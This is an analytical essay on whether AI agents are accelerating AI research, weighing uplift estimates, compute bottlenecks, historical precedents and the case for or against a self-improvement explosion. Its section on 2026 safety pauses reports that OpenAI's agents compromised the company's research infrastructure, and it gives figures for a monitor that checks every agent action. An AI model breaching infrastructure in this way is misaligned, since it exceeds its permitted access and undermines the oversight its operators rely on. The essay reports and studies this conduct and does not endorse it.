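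OpenAI attaches caveats to most of these numbers. The rise in experiments coincided with heavier use of agents, but the company's computing power also grew. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI thinks that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research but that the overall pace probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

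### How much faster the researchers work

Estimates of how much more productive AI makes employees depend on the comparison used. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines researcher uplift as how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI, at everything including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally productive. Asking how many extra staff would replace the AI gives a larger number, because ten people rarely do as much as one person with ten times the hours. Asking how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI can give an even larger one.

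One of Anthropic's examples shows why that last question can mislead. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that removed nearly all of one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Before AI, nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic's poll avoided part of this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but it still relied on their impressions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Individual answers also vary widely. A comment under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* on the forum LessWrong quotes an earlier survey of 16 staff about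 Claude Opus 4.6, in which estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a mean of about 2.5. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview is about 1.55 times, and he believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Kwa tried to calculate researcher uplift from the code figures instead. He supposes that researchers spent a share b of their time on coding before AI, that AI does not speed up anything else, and that code output has risen M-fold. In the simplest economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function,

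researcher uplift = M^b

With b at one half and M at 8, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. Amdahl's law would limit it to 2 for the same time share. The difference comes from the extra code, because Amdahl's law fixes the mix of work, so total code can at most double if non-coding work does not speed up. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either researchers found valuable uses for much more code or much of the extra code has little value.

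Kwa assumes that researchers write extra code only where it helps their research as much as other work would. The answer then barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become far faster, and they would spend the time saved on everything else. If code replaces other work well, a smaller speed-up would lead them to write the same amount.

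| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa regards the first row as implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. But Demirer and colleagues estimate a similar elasticity at about 0.25 for software development outside the laboratories. If code and other research work are about as hard to substitute for each other, the eightfold rise must include a lot of code that adds little to research.

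There is some evidence that developers write more lines of code per task when they can use AI. In METR's 2025 trial, they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the rise in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, and Kwa's version of the model that separates routine from important code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. His METR colleague Nate Rush suspects that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very low value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess.

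Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, and notes that help with other work would raise it. If AI also made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83 would become 3.22. A researcher uplift between 1.5 and 3 therefore seems more likely than 4, but nearly all the evidence comes from one company's code counts and polls.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

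Research on AI also needs computing power for experiments, and AI tools do not directly supply more of it. The simplest way to allow for this is

overall research uplift = (researcher uplift)^a

where a is a number between 0 and 1 and computing power stays fixed. If a is 1, progress speeds up as much as the researchers do. If a is one half, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the pace of progress. In general, doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/a), so an estimate of the uplift needed gives the value of a.

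Kwa guesses that overall progress would double when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5 times, which makes a about 0.55. He takes the exponent from Greenblatt, who thinks that progress in algorithms grows roughly as

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Greenblatt himself estimates that a larger uplift is needed, because he attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to bigger training runs, which faster research does not speed up. On this split, a researcher uplift of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress as a whole (2/3) × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling AI progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. He also thinks exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 are somewhat plausible, which would put the required uplift at about 3.7 and 21, respectively.

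Anthropic's estimate is much higher. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic reports that technical staff estimated their uplift at about 4 times on average. It then estimates that doubling overall progress by this route would take "roughly an order of magnitude larger" uplift than it observed. The figure of 40 times, which Greenblatt discusses, is inferred by multiplying 4 by 10, and Anthropic never gives it. An uplift of 40 times would give a value of about 0.19 for a.

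| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift needed to double progress | Implied a | Overall uplift if researchers are 1.55 times as fast | Overall uplift if they are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 2.1 |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | 5.3 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 1.8 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Greenblatt understands its model | about 8 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
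| Anthropic, by inference | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

On these estimates, AI had sped up overall progress by between 1.09 and 2.1 times in spring 2026. Todd estimates about 1.2 times in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, starting from a researcher uplift of 1.6. Anthropic's survey result is therefore consistent with its claim of less than a doubling in every row except Kwa's, where an uplift of 4 would speed up progress by slightly more than 2 times.

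Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, so it is unclear why it differs so much from the others. The survey may explain part of the gap. If the real uplift was 1.55 times and Anthropic's staff reported 4, then ten times the real uplift would be about 15, and *a* would be about 0.25. Greenblatt similarly suggests that the company expects a doubling when its informal survey gives a figure of 40.

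The rest of the difference may come from diminishing returns. Greenblatt's formula gives the speed-up at a single moment. Anthropic is asking whether the pace would stay doubled, and it expects each advance to make the next one harder. In the chip model described earlier, a one-time improvement in tools sped up progress only for a while. Keeping AI progress at twice its old pace would require researcher uplift to keep growing, so an estimate for a lasting doubling should be higher than one for a momentary doubling. That could explain some of the difference, though a factor of ten seems a lot to attribute to it.

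### Whether researchers can make up for missing computing power

The power formula makes the strong assumption that a large enough uplift can always double the pace of research, however scarce computing power is. That would be wrong if researchers could achieve little without computing power for their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing power and staff can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the laboratories' mix of the two changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. A firm that can easily replace one with the other will use much more of whichever gets cheaper.

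The baseline specification gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, meaning that computing power and researchers are good substitutes. The "frontier experiments" specification gives about zero, meaning that adding more of one is useless without more of the other. The estimates differ because the two specifications define a unit of computing power differently.

Suppose that salaries double while the price of computing power halves, so that computing becomes four times cheaper relative to researchers. If a laboratory responds by increasing its computing power per researcher 20-fold, the elasticity of substitution between the two is ln 20 / ln 4, or about 2.2. But suppose the newest models also need 20 times as much computing power to train, and that a useful experiment has to grow with them. The laboratory then runs the same number of useful experiments per researcher as before, although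 each one has become five times as expensive relative to a salary. Measured in experiments rather than computing power, the elasticity is zero, because the ratio of experiments to researchers did not change when their relative price did.

The choice between the two depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Anthropic's evidence leans towards the need for large ones. According to its system card for Mythos Preview, making researchers faster does not speed up progress equally, partly because promising ideas must be tested at scale. Its June essay describes Claude agents that studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open safety problem. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, but their result did not carry over cleanly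 to models of the size Anthropic sells.

However, the frontier specification leaves out the possibility that a laboratory short of chips can design smaller tests. The data can't settle the matter either. They cover only four companies over about ten years, during which salaries and model sizes both rose while computing got cheaper, and they end before coding agents came into use.

The consequences of the choice are very large. The table keeps Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for researchers and 0.45 for computing power, and changes only the elasticity of substitution between them (s). With computing power fixed, an uplift of U gives

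overall research uplift = (0.55 × U^r + 0.45)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Overall uplift if researchers are 4 times as fast | Researcher uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (Whitfill and Wu's baseline) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 (the power formula) | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 0.47 | 1.7 | about 40 |
| About 0 (frontier experiments) | 1.0 | Impossible |

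Anthropic and Greenblatt could therefore agree on how much researchers matter today and still arrive at 40 times and 3.5 times, if Anthropic thinks computing power and researchers are harder to substitute for each other. Greenblatt considers an elasticity close to 1 more likely. The table also shows why measurements of current uplift are a poor guide to the future. For elasticities between 0.47 and 1, an uplift of 4 gives an overall speed-up of 1.7 to 2.1. These speed-ups would be hard to tell apart in practice, but the uplift needed to double the pace varies by a factor of ten. Below about 0.46, no researcher uplift would double the pace.

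### What the capability trend can reveal

Capability trends are another way to judge whether the tools have sped up progress. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates an acceleration in its Capabilities Index to April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster, at roughly 15 points a year. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, about the same.

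Coding agents could not have started the speed-up, because Claude Code came out in February 2025, ten months after it began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Around the time these models appeared, laboratories also began to train models more heavily by trial and error and to use more computing power for each answer.

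Epoch tested several growth curves on four measures and compared how well each predicted later data. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at its tasks and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not trained them for. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

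A steady rate since 2024 fits a small effect better than a large one. If AI tools had made progress 1.2 times as fast, the index would have risen about 18 points a year instead of 15. That difference would be hard to detect over a few months, because each new model raises the index in a single jump. If the tools had made progress 1.75 times as fast, as an uplift of 4 implies in Greenblatt's model, the index would have risen about 26 points a year, and Epoch would probably have noticed after about a year. But researchers did not estimate an uplift of 4 until March 2026, and models they built with Mythos Preview's help had little time to appear by September.

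The comparison also assumes that progress would have stayed at 15 points a year without the tools, but it could have sped up or slowed down. Kwa notes that laboratories' computing power is tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45, that alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. If the index still climbs at a constant rate, each point must be getting harder to gain. The tools may then have prevented a slowdown, as design software may have done for chips.

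Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, showed stronger signs of acceleration. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculates that its models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one places the break in the trend. Todd estimates that the models made about six months of progress in two months. Both calculations rest largely on one model, and few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure that model accurately.

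Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of progress. In interviews, the people responsible for the advances credited human research done with little help from the weaker models available at the time. The company admits that it can't publish the supporting details, though it showed more to outside reviewers. It also followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

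Anthropic also argued, less convincingly, that the speed-up before Mythos Preview could only have come from earlier models, so it would not show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. Greenblatt objects that if weaker models had greatly accelerated research, one should expect a stronger model to accelerate it more.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion that the jump was not the start of a new trend. Anthropic found that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the trend from before Mythos Preview, according to a comment under the LessWrong analysis *Over eight months of progress in two*. In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as on the expected trend for AI research and well below the level of its human engineers. Part of the jump may also have been Anthropic catching up with the rest of the industry. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that when the technologist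 Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the whole industry. Greenblatt has questioned whether that comparison is meaningful.

### Safety pauses in 2026

Safety measures also slowed some of the work in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Most of the experiments that continued on Astra, its most capable family of models, tested security improvements.

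On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall as OpenAI's researchers shifted work to less capable models. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%.

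If capability grows more slowly in late 2026, these restrictions will be part of the cause, so the slowdown will be weak evidence that AI tools do little for research. Two weeks is only about 4% of a year, but the effect could last longer because staff had to rebuild their workflows around the new controls.

Some of the work of using agents safely is permanent. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and a separate system sent about 50 cases a week to people. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work of all kinds. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out.

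## How far the precedents carry over to AI laboratories

David set limits on his own comparison of the computer with the dynamo. In 1989 and 1990, he used factory electrification to argue that it was perhaps too soon to be disappointed in computers. He did not claim that a surge in productivity had to follow, or that computers would spread at any particular pace.

He argued for patience because the diffusion formula predicts a late peak and computers were still far from the halfway mark. They supplied about 5% of the services American firms got from their equipment in 1985 and about 14% in 1990.

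David also found two nearly equal growth rates. The horsepower of motors on the factory floor rose relative to total factory horsepower by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914. Computers' share of equipment services rose by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997, if one accepts his extrapolation for the last five years. He warned that such matches are probably coincidences and do not show that the causes are the same. Later events support his warning. On that trend, computers would have passed the halfway mark by about 2000, yet the productivity upturn of those years was much narrower than the surge of the 1920s and faded after 2004.

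Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the older case was little help in predicting timing. David replied that the gap was smaller than it looked. Computing services became 7.9% cheaper each year between 1987 and 1993, while electricity prices fell by 1.3% a year in 1892–1902, 6.8% in the following decade and 10% in 1912–1920. He also thought the objection missed the point, because the pace of change depends on how hard it is to alter everything around the new technology. Likewise, cheaper AI agents shorten the delay only if their cost was the obstacle, so the older cases are most useful as a list of obstacles to look for.

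### Which old obstacles exist in a laboratory

| Cause of the delay or loss | Clearest older case | Does it operate in an AI laboratory? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Electric motors in American factories | Barely for the tools, but yes for delegating whole projects | Wider delegation |
| Durable old equipment | Steam-era factory buildings | Barely for software, but yes for data centres and training runs | New data centres, shorter runs |
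| Reorganisation | French cotton mills | Yes, especially in directing and checking agents | Better procedures |
| Uncounted investment | Redesign of work around computers | Probably, but laboratories publish no figures on staff time | Finishing the new procedures |
| Fixed complementary inputs | Human trials of new drugs | Yes, above all computing power for experiments | More computing power, or smaller experiments that teach as much |
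| Harder problems | Chip research | Yes | Nothing, though better tools can outweigh it |
| Weak output measures | Services and software in the 1990s | Yes, with errors in both directions | Counts of finished research results |

Slow adoption of the tools explains little of any delay at AI laboratories, because the companies that make them are also among their heaviest users. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading companies.

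Delegation of whole projects to AI is much less advanced, and it may be the better parallel to unit drive. Anthropic says that between 2023 and 2025 its staff copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. This left the work organized as before, as when factories used electric motors to turn their old line shafts. In 2025 and 2026 agents began to edit entire files. Giving an agent a research question and the computing power to answer it would change how the work is organized.

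According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. If every delegated task saved the same amount of time, the formula for the diffusion of electricity in factories would already place Anthropic on the steep part of the curve. But staff probably delegate the easiest work first, and nobody knows how much time delegating each step saves. Factories could also switch completely to electricity, whereas some research may always need people.

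Old equipment is a smaller obstacle for AI laboratories than it was for steam-era factories. A laboratory can rewrite much of its software in weeks, and its older chips can run new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would mean that about 70% of it is less than a year old. But a laboratory can't quickly increase its computing power or shorten a training run. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that the main training phase of the most powerful systems can occupy a large data centre for several months.

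Reorganisation should take less time than it did in the French cotton mills, because teams in one company can copy each other's procedures within days. But each new model can make last year's procedures obsolete, so teams have to keep learning new ones.

Some of that learning amounts to uncounted investment. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he spends about 10 hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working with AI. In a 50-hour week, he would have to become 25% more productive in the other 40 hours to break even. Laboratories also invest computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started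 at 1% or less, and it cannot keep growing at that rate indefinitely.

The strongest parallel to drug research is the computing power for experiments, which plays the role that human trials play for new drugs. About 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Spending also indicates how much researchers matter, because in growth accounting an input's share of cost indicates what it adds to output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. The exponent on researcher uplift would then be about 0.33, between the 0.55 that Greenblatt favours and the 0.19 that Anthropic's statements imply. This is only a rough check, because laboratories may not divide their budgets efficiently while prices change so fast.

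Problems may be getting harder faster in AI than they did in chip research. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency took about twice as much research as the one before. Each doubling of chip density took only about 15% more. But the comparison depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and estimates of that vary widely. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest figure in the paper, each doubling took about 40% more research.

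One reason output measures are weak in the laboratories is that benchmark scores can hide unreliability. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with small changes in the task, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks is useful because people can give it those tasks. An agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task also scores 70% on a benchmark, but it needs constant checking. An index built from such scores can therefore rise faster than the tools' value to researchers.

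### When the tool's output is a better tool

The biggest difference from the older cases is that an AI laboratory uses its own tool to build a better version of it. Electric motors did not help engineers design better motors. Chips come closest, since computers help engineers design better chips, but that feedback loop ran for decades without accelerating progress. How far the precedents apply to AI laboratories therefore depends on how strong their feedback loop is.

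Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop as a product of three terms. They combine staff, AI agents and computing for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. AI progress accelerates by itself, with human labour and computing power held fixed, if

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The first of the three terms, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows in the long run when research effort grows by 1%. It is set at 1, because both have tripled each year. The third term is the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index gains as algorithms improve, estimated at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement, or about 4.5 per doubling. The middle term is the percentage by which research effort rises with each point on the index. It has to reach 1/6.5, or about 15%,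 for the product of the three terms to reach 1.

Suppose a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency and so gains 4.5 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort roughly doubles. The next doubling requires that same increase, so it takes no longer than the last. If each point adds only 9%, effort grows about 1.5 times, and the next doubling takes about a third longer. Progress continues but slows, unless the laboratory adds staff or chips.

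The 9% is the productivity gain per point on the index, which rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with Claude Code in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the tools had no clear effect at the start of that period and made researchers four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. Spreading the fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9%.

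Each number could be wrong by enough to matter. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year and research effort threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently because of coding agents, which would push the threshold back up. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and using Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 instead lowers the 9% to about 3%. The gain also describes what researchers produce, and their labour is only part of research effort. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If half of the gain, a doubling, came in the last four points, each of those points added about 17%. Most of the known errors make the loop look stronger than it is, so it seems more likely than not that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though the calibration can't show how close the threshold is.

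*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* connects the threshold to the older causes of delay partly by including the fraction of each potential gain that survives review, testing and integration into the next model. If 60% of the gain survives, a loop with a strength of 1.5 before these losses falls to 0.9. Better procedures could therefore move a laboratory past the threshold without any improvement in its models, whereas reorganising a factory brought a one-time gain.

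The other feature is the time it takes for an improvement to lead to a better research tool. If each development cycle multiplies an advance by 1.2, the advance doubles in almost four cycles, or about two years with six-month cycles. Once the length of the cycle limits progress, adding staff or computing power does not help. Laboratories also borrow from one another, so the industry as a whole could cross the threshold even if no single company did.

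### Why a speed-up might fizzle

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.82 times as efficient. Amdahl's law, applied here to algorithms instead of working hours, limits the total gain to a factor of 2 however much that process improves.

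Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Agents make quick progress on tasks like Anthropic's small training program until there is little left to improve.

A shortage of computing power could end the acceleration in two ways. Researchers may need more computing power for experiments, though the available estimates leave this open. New algorithms may also help only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If that pattern holds, a laboratory whose computing power stopped growing would gradually lose the benefit of its own discoveries.

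Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may actually come from data. Filtering training text looks like a one-time gain, whereas people or AI systems can keep creating practice tasks for later training. The acceleration could also stay narrow, with agents getting much better at optimising things that a computer can check, including their own algorithms, while other abilities lag. Agents would then keep improving those algorithms, but most people would notice little change.

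Politics can also slow the building of data centres. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Better models can help finance further progress by bringing in revenue that pays for chips. For now, though, laboratories get most of their money from investors, so their spending depends on expectations of AI and could fall before the technology disappoints.

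Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in their note for METR that they do not find the evidence for any one of these obstacles overwhelming. That is reasonable for each obstacle separately, but any one of them would be enough to stop the acceleration, so the chance that at least one does is higher than the chance that any particular one does.

### The case for slow change

The best-known argument that AI will follow the older precedents is Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the essay groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

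In his 2026 talk, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users try these out, and organisations restructure around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades, citing the electrification of factories, and has barely begun, even in software. He also thinks coding was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result have not become faster.

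He applies this to the economy, and explicitly makes an exception for a break with past patterns, such as AI that improves itself. So the framework does not predict that AI laboratories will change slowly, and one of his comparisons even suggests the opposite. He says that working out how to reorganise a factory was not the electricity company's job, just as restructuring other industries is not a job for AI companies alone. But a laboratory that restructures its own research both supplies the technology and reorganises its work around it.

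Narayanan gives a separate reason not to expect too much from self-improvement. AI is much better at tasks whose results people can verify, such as making a program faster, than at coming up with original ideas. A company could claim that AI had built its successor when it had only tested many small changes automatically and kept the ones that worked. He also argues that faster laboratory research would not remove outside obstacles such as clinical trials.

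This may be right about the economy, but research in the laboratories could still speed up. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, many of which are easy to verify. Some evidence also suggests that models are getting better at research judgement. When Anthropic compared human and AI decisions about what to do next in research, Claude models from 2025 beat people about half the time and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. However, Anthropic ran that test on its own models, and choosing a next step is a much smaller task than choosing a research direction.

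Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects friction inside the laboratories too. He thinks agents will do well at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers combine many ideas and balance many measures. AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, caused intense excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his work.

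His main argument is that adding agents helps only up to a point. One researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, so running more of them adds repetition. And because experiments are so expensive, managers will still decide who gets the chips.

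One researcher could direct far more than 40 agents by having agents supervise other agents, but Lambert expects the supervising agents to run into the same difficulty before long. If he is right, the benefit would flatten as laboratories add agents but rise again with each better model. OpenAI's agents already work more than three hours for every hour of human labour, so the company could measure how much the most recent hours added.

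Lambert's forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential is hard to test because the result depends on the scale used. Since 2024, Epoch's index has risen along a nearly straight line, which would support the forecast, while the algorithmic efficiency behind it has grown exponentially, which would count against it.

### The case for an explosion

Eth and Davidson consider what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research. Doubling the efficiency of the software then lets a laboratory run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder the next doubling is.

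They illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. In one example, the first doubling takes two papers, the second six and the third 18. The number of researchers doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. In the other, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months. They accept that physical limits would prevent this in reality, but think those limits may be far away.

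Cunningham and colleagues put the dividing line at a return to research of 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and figures between 0.8 and 3.5 for other kinds of software. After adding improvements that such estimates miss, Eth and Davidson guess a value between 1 and 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stays fixed, because past discoveries came while computing power was growing.

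They suggest ways around the main bottlenecks. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training runs could also get shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could make each run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective computing into it. They conclude that long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

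These answers are plausible but mostly untested at the scale that matters. A shorter run uses up efficiency that would otherwise improve the model, so each generation improves less. Small experiments don't always predict large ones, as Anthropic found when a method its agents discovered did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. A best guess of 0.5 to 2 leaves both outcomes open.

Progress would also look dramatic at first in the fizzle that Eth and Davidson describe. If software initially doubled in a month and each doubling took 35% longer than the last, it would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. A single very fast year would therefore be poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

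In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further than Eth and Davidson on timing. He says he reluctantly believes that AI research will be automated from end to end, and he puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Forecasters in a 2025 METR study were more cautious about a related question, whether growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave it 8%. But they made these forecasts before agents did much of the work in the laboratories.

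### Telling a delay from a limit

A laboratory could test whether slow reorganisation explains its missing gains by letting some teams, chosen at random, delegate whole projects to agents while the others keep their current procedures. If the reorganised teams produce more with the same models, the remaining gain depends on learning how to organise the work, as it did in French cotton spinning. The laboratory should count finished results, such as confirmed reductions in training cost, and give every team the same computing power. Otherwise a faster team may take chips from a slower one, with no gain for the company as a whole.

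Another test is to keep some teams on one model for six months. If their uplift keeps rising, they are still learning to use the model. If it levels off and rises only when a new model arrives, they are waiting for a better tool, as mine and mill owners did with steam. The data on Copilot and Claude Code outside the laboratories look more like steam. Staff might object to keeping an old model, but that would be easier to accept than METR's request that developers work without AI.

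Laboratories could use records of staff time to estimate how much investment might be going uncounted. If researchers spend 10% of their hours building new procedures, stopping that work would raise their output by at most about 11%, so this investment alone cannot explain why an expected doubling of output has not appeared. Recording staff time also costs less than running a randomised trial.

To find out whether computing power sets a lasting limit, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Doubling is too small a change to settle the most important disagreement. With Greenblatt's weights, twice the researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.46 if researchers and computing power substitute for each other as he thinks, and 1.37 if the elasticity is as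 low as Anthropic's figure of 40 times would imply. Survey answers are not precise enough to tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, the two figures are about 3.5 and 1.9, so the survey should ask about that too. Better still, a laboratory could give randomly chosen projects ten times the usual number of agents while keeping the computing power for experiments the same.

The obstacles in the laboratories also suggest a date by which a delayed gain should appear. Developers at the software company that He and colleagues studied took about nine months to reach most of their gain. A better procedure then has to pass through one or two development cycles before it affects a released model. With six-month cycles, gains from the reorganisation under way in autumn 2026 should be visible by about mid-2028. If computing power is the limit, the gain should appear when the next data centre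 opens. But more computing power speeds up research even without AI tools, so progress after that date would be weak evidence of the tools' effect. If the teams that reorganised in 2026 are no further ahead by mid-2028 than those that did not, delay will no longer be a good explanation for the missing gain.
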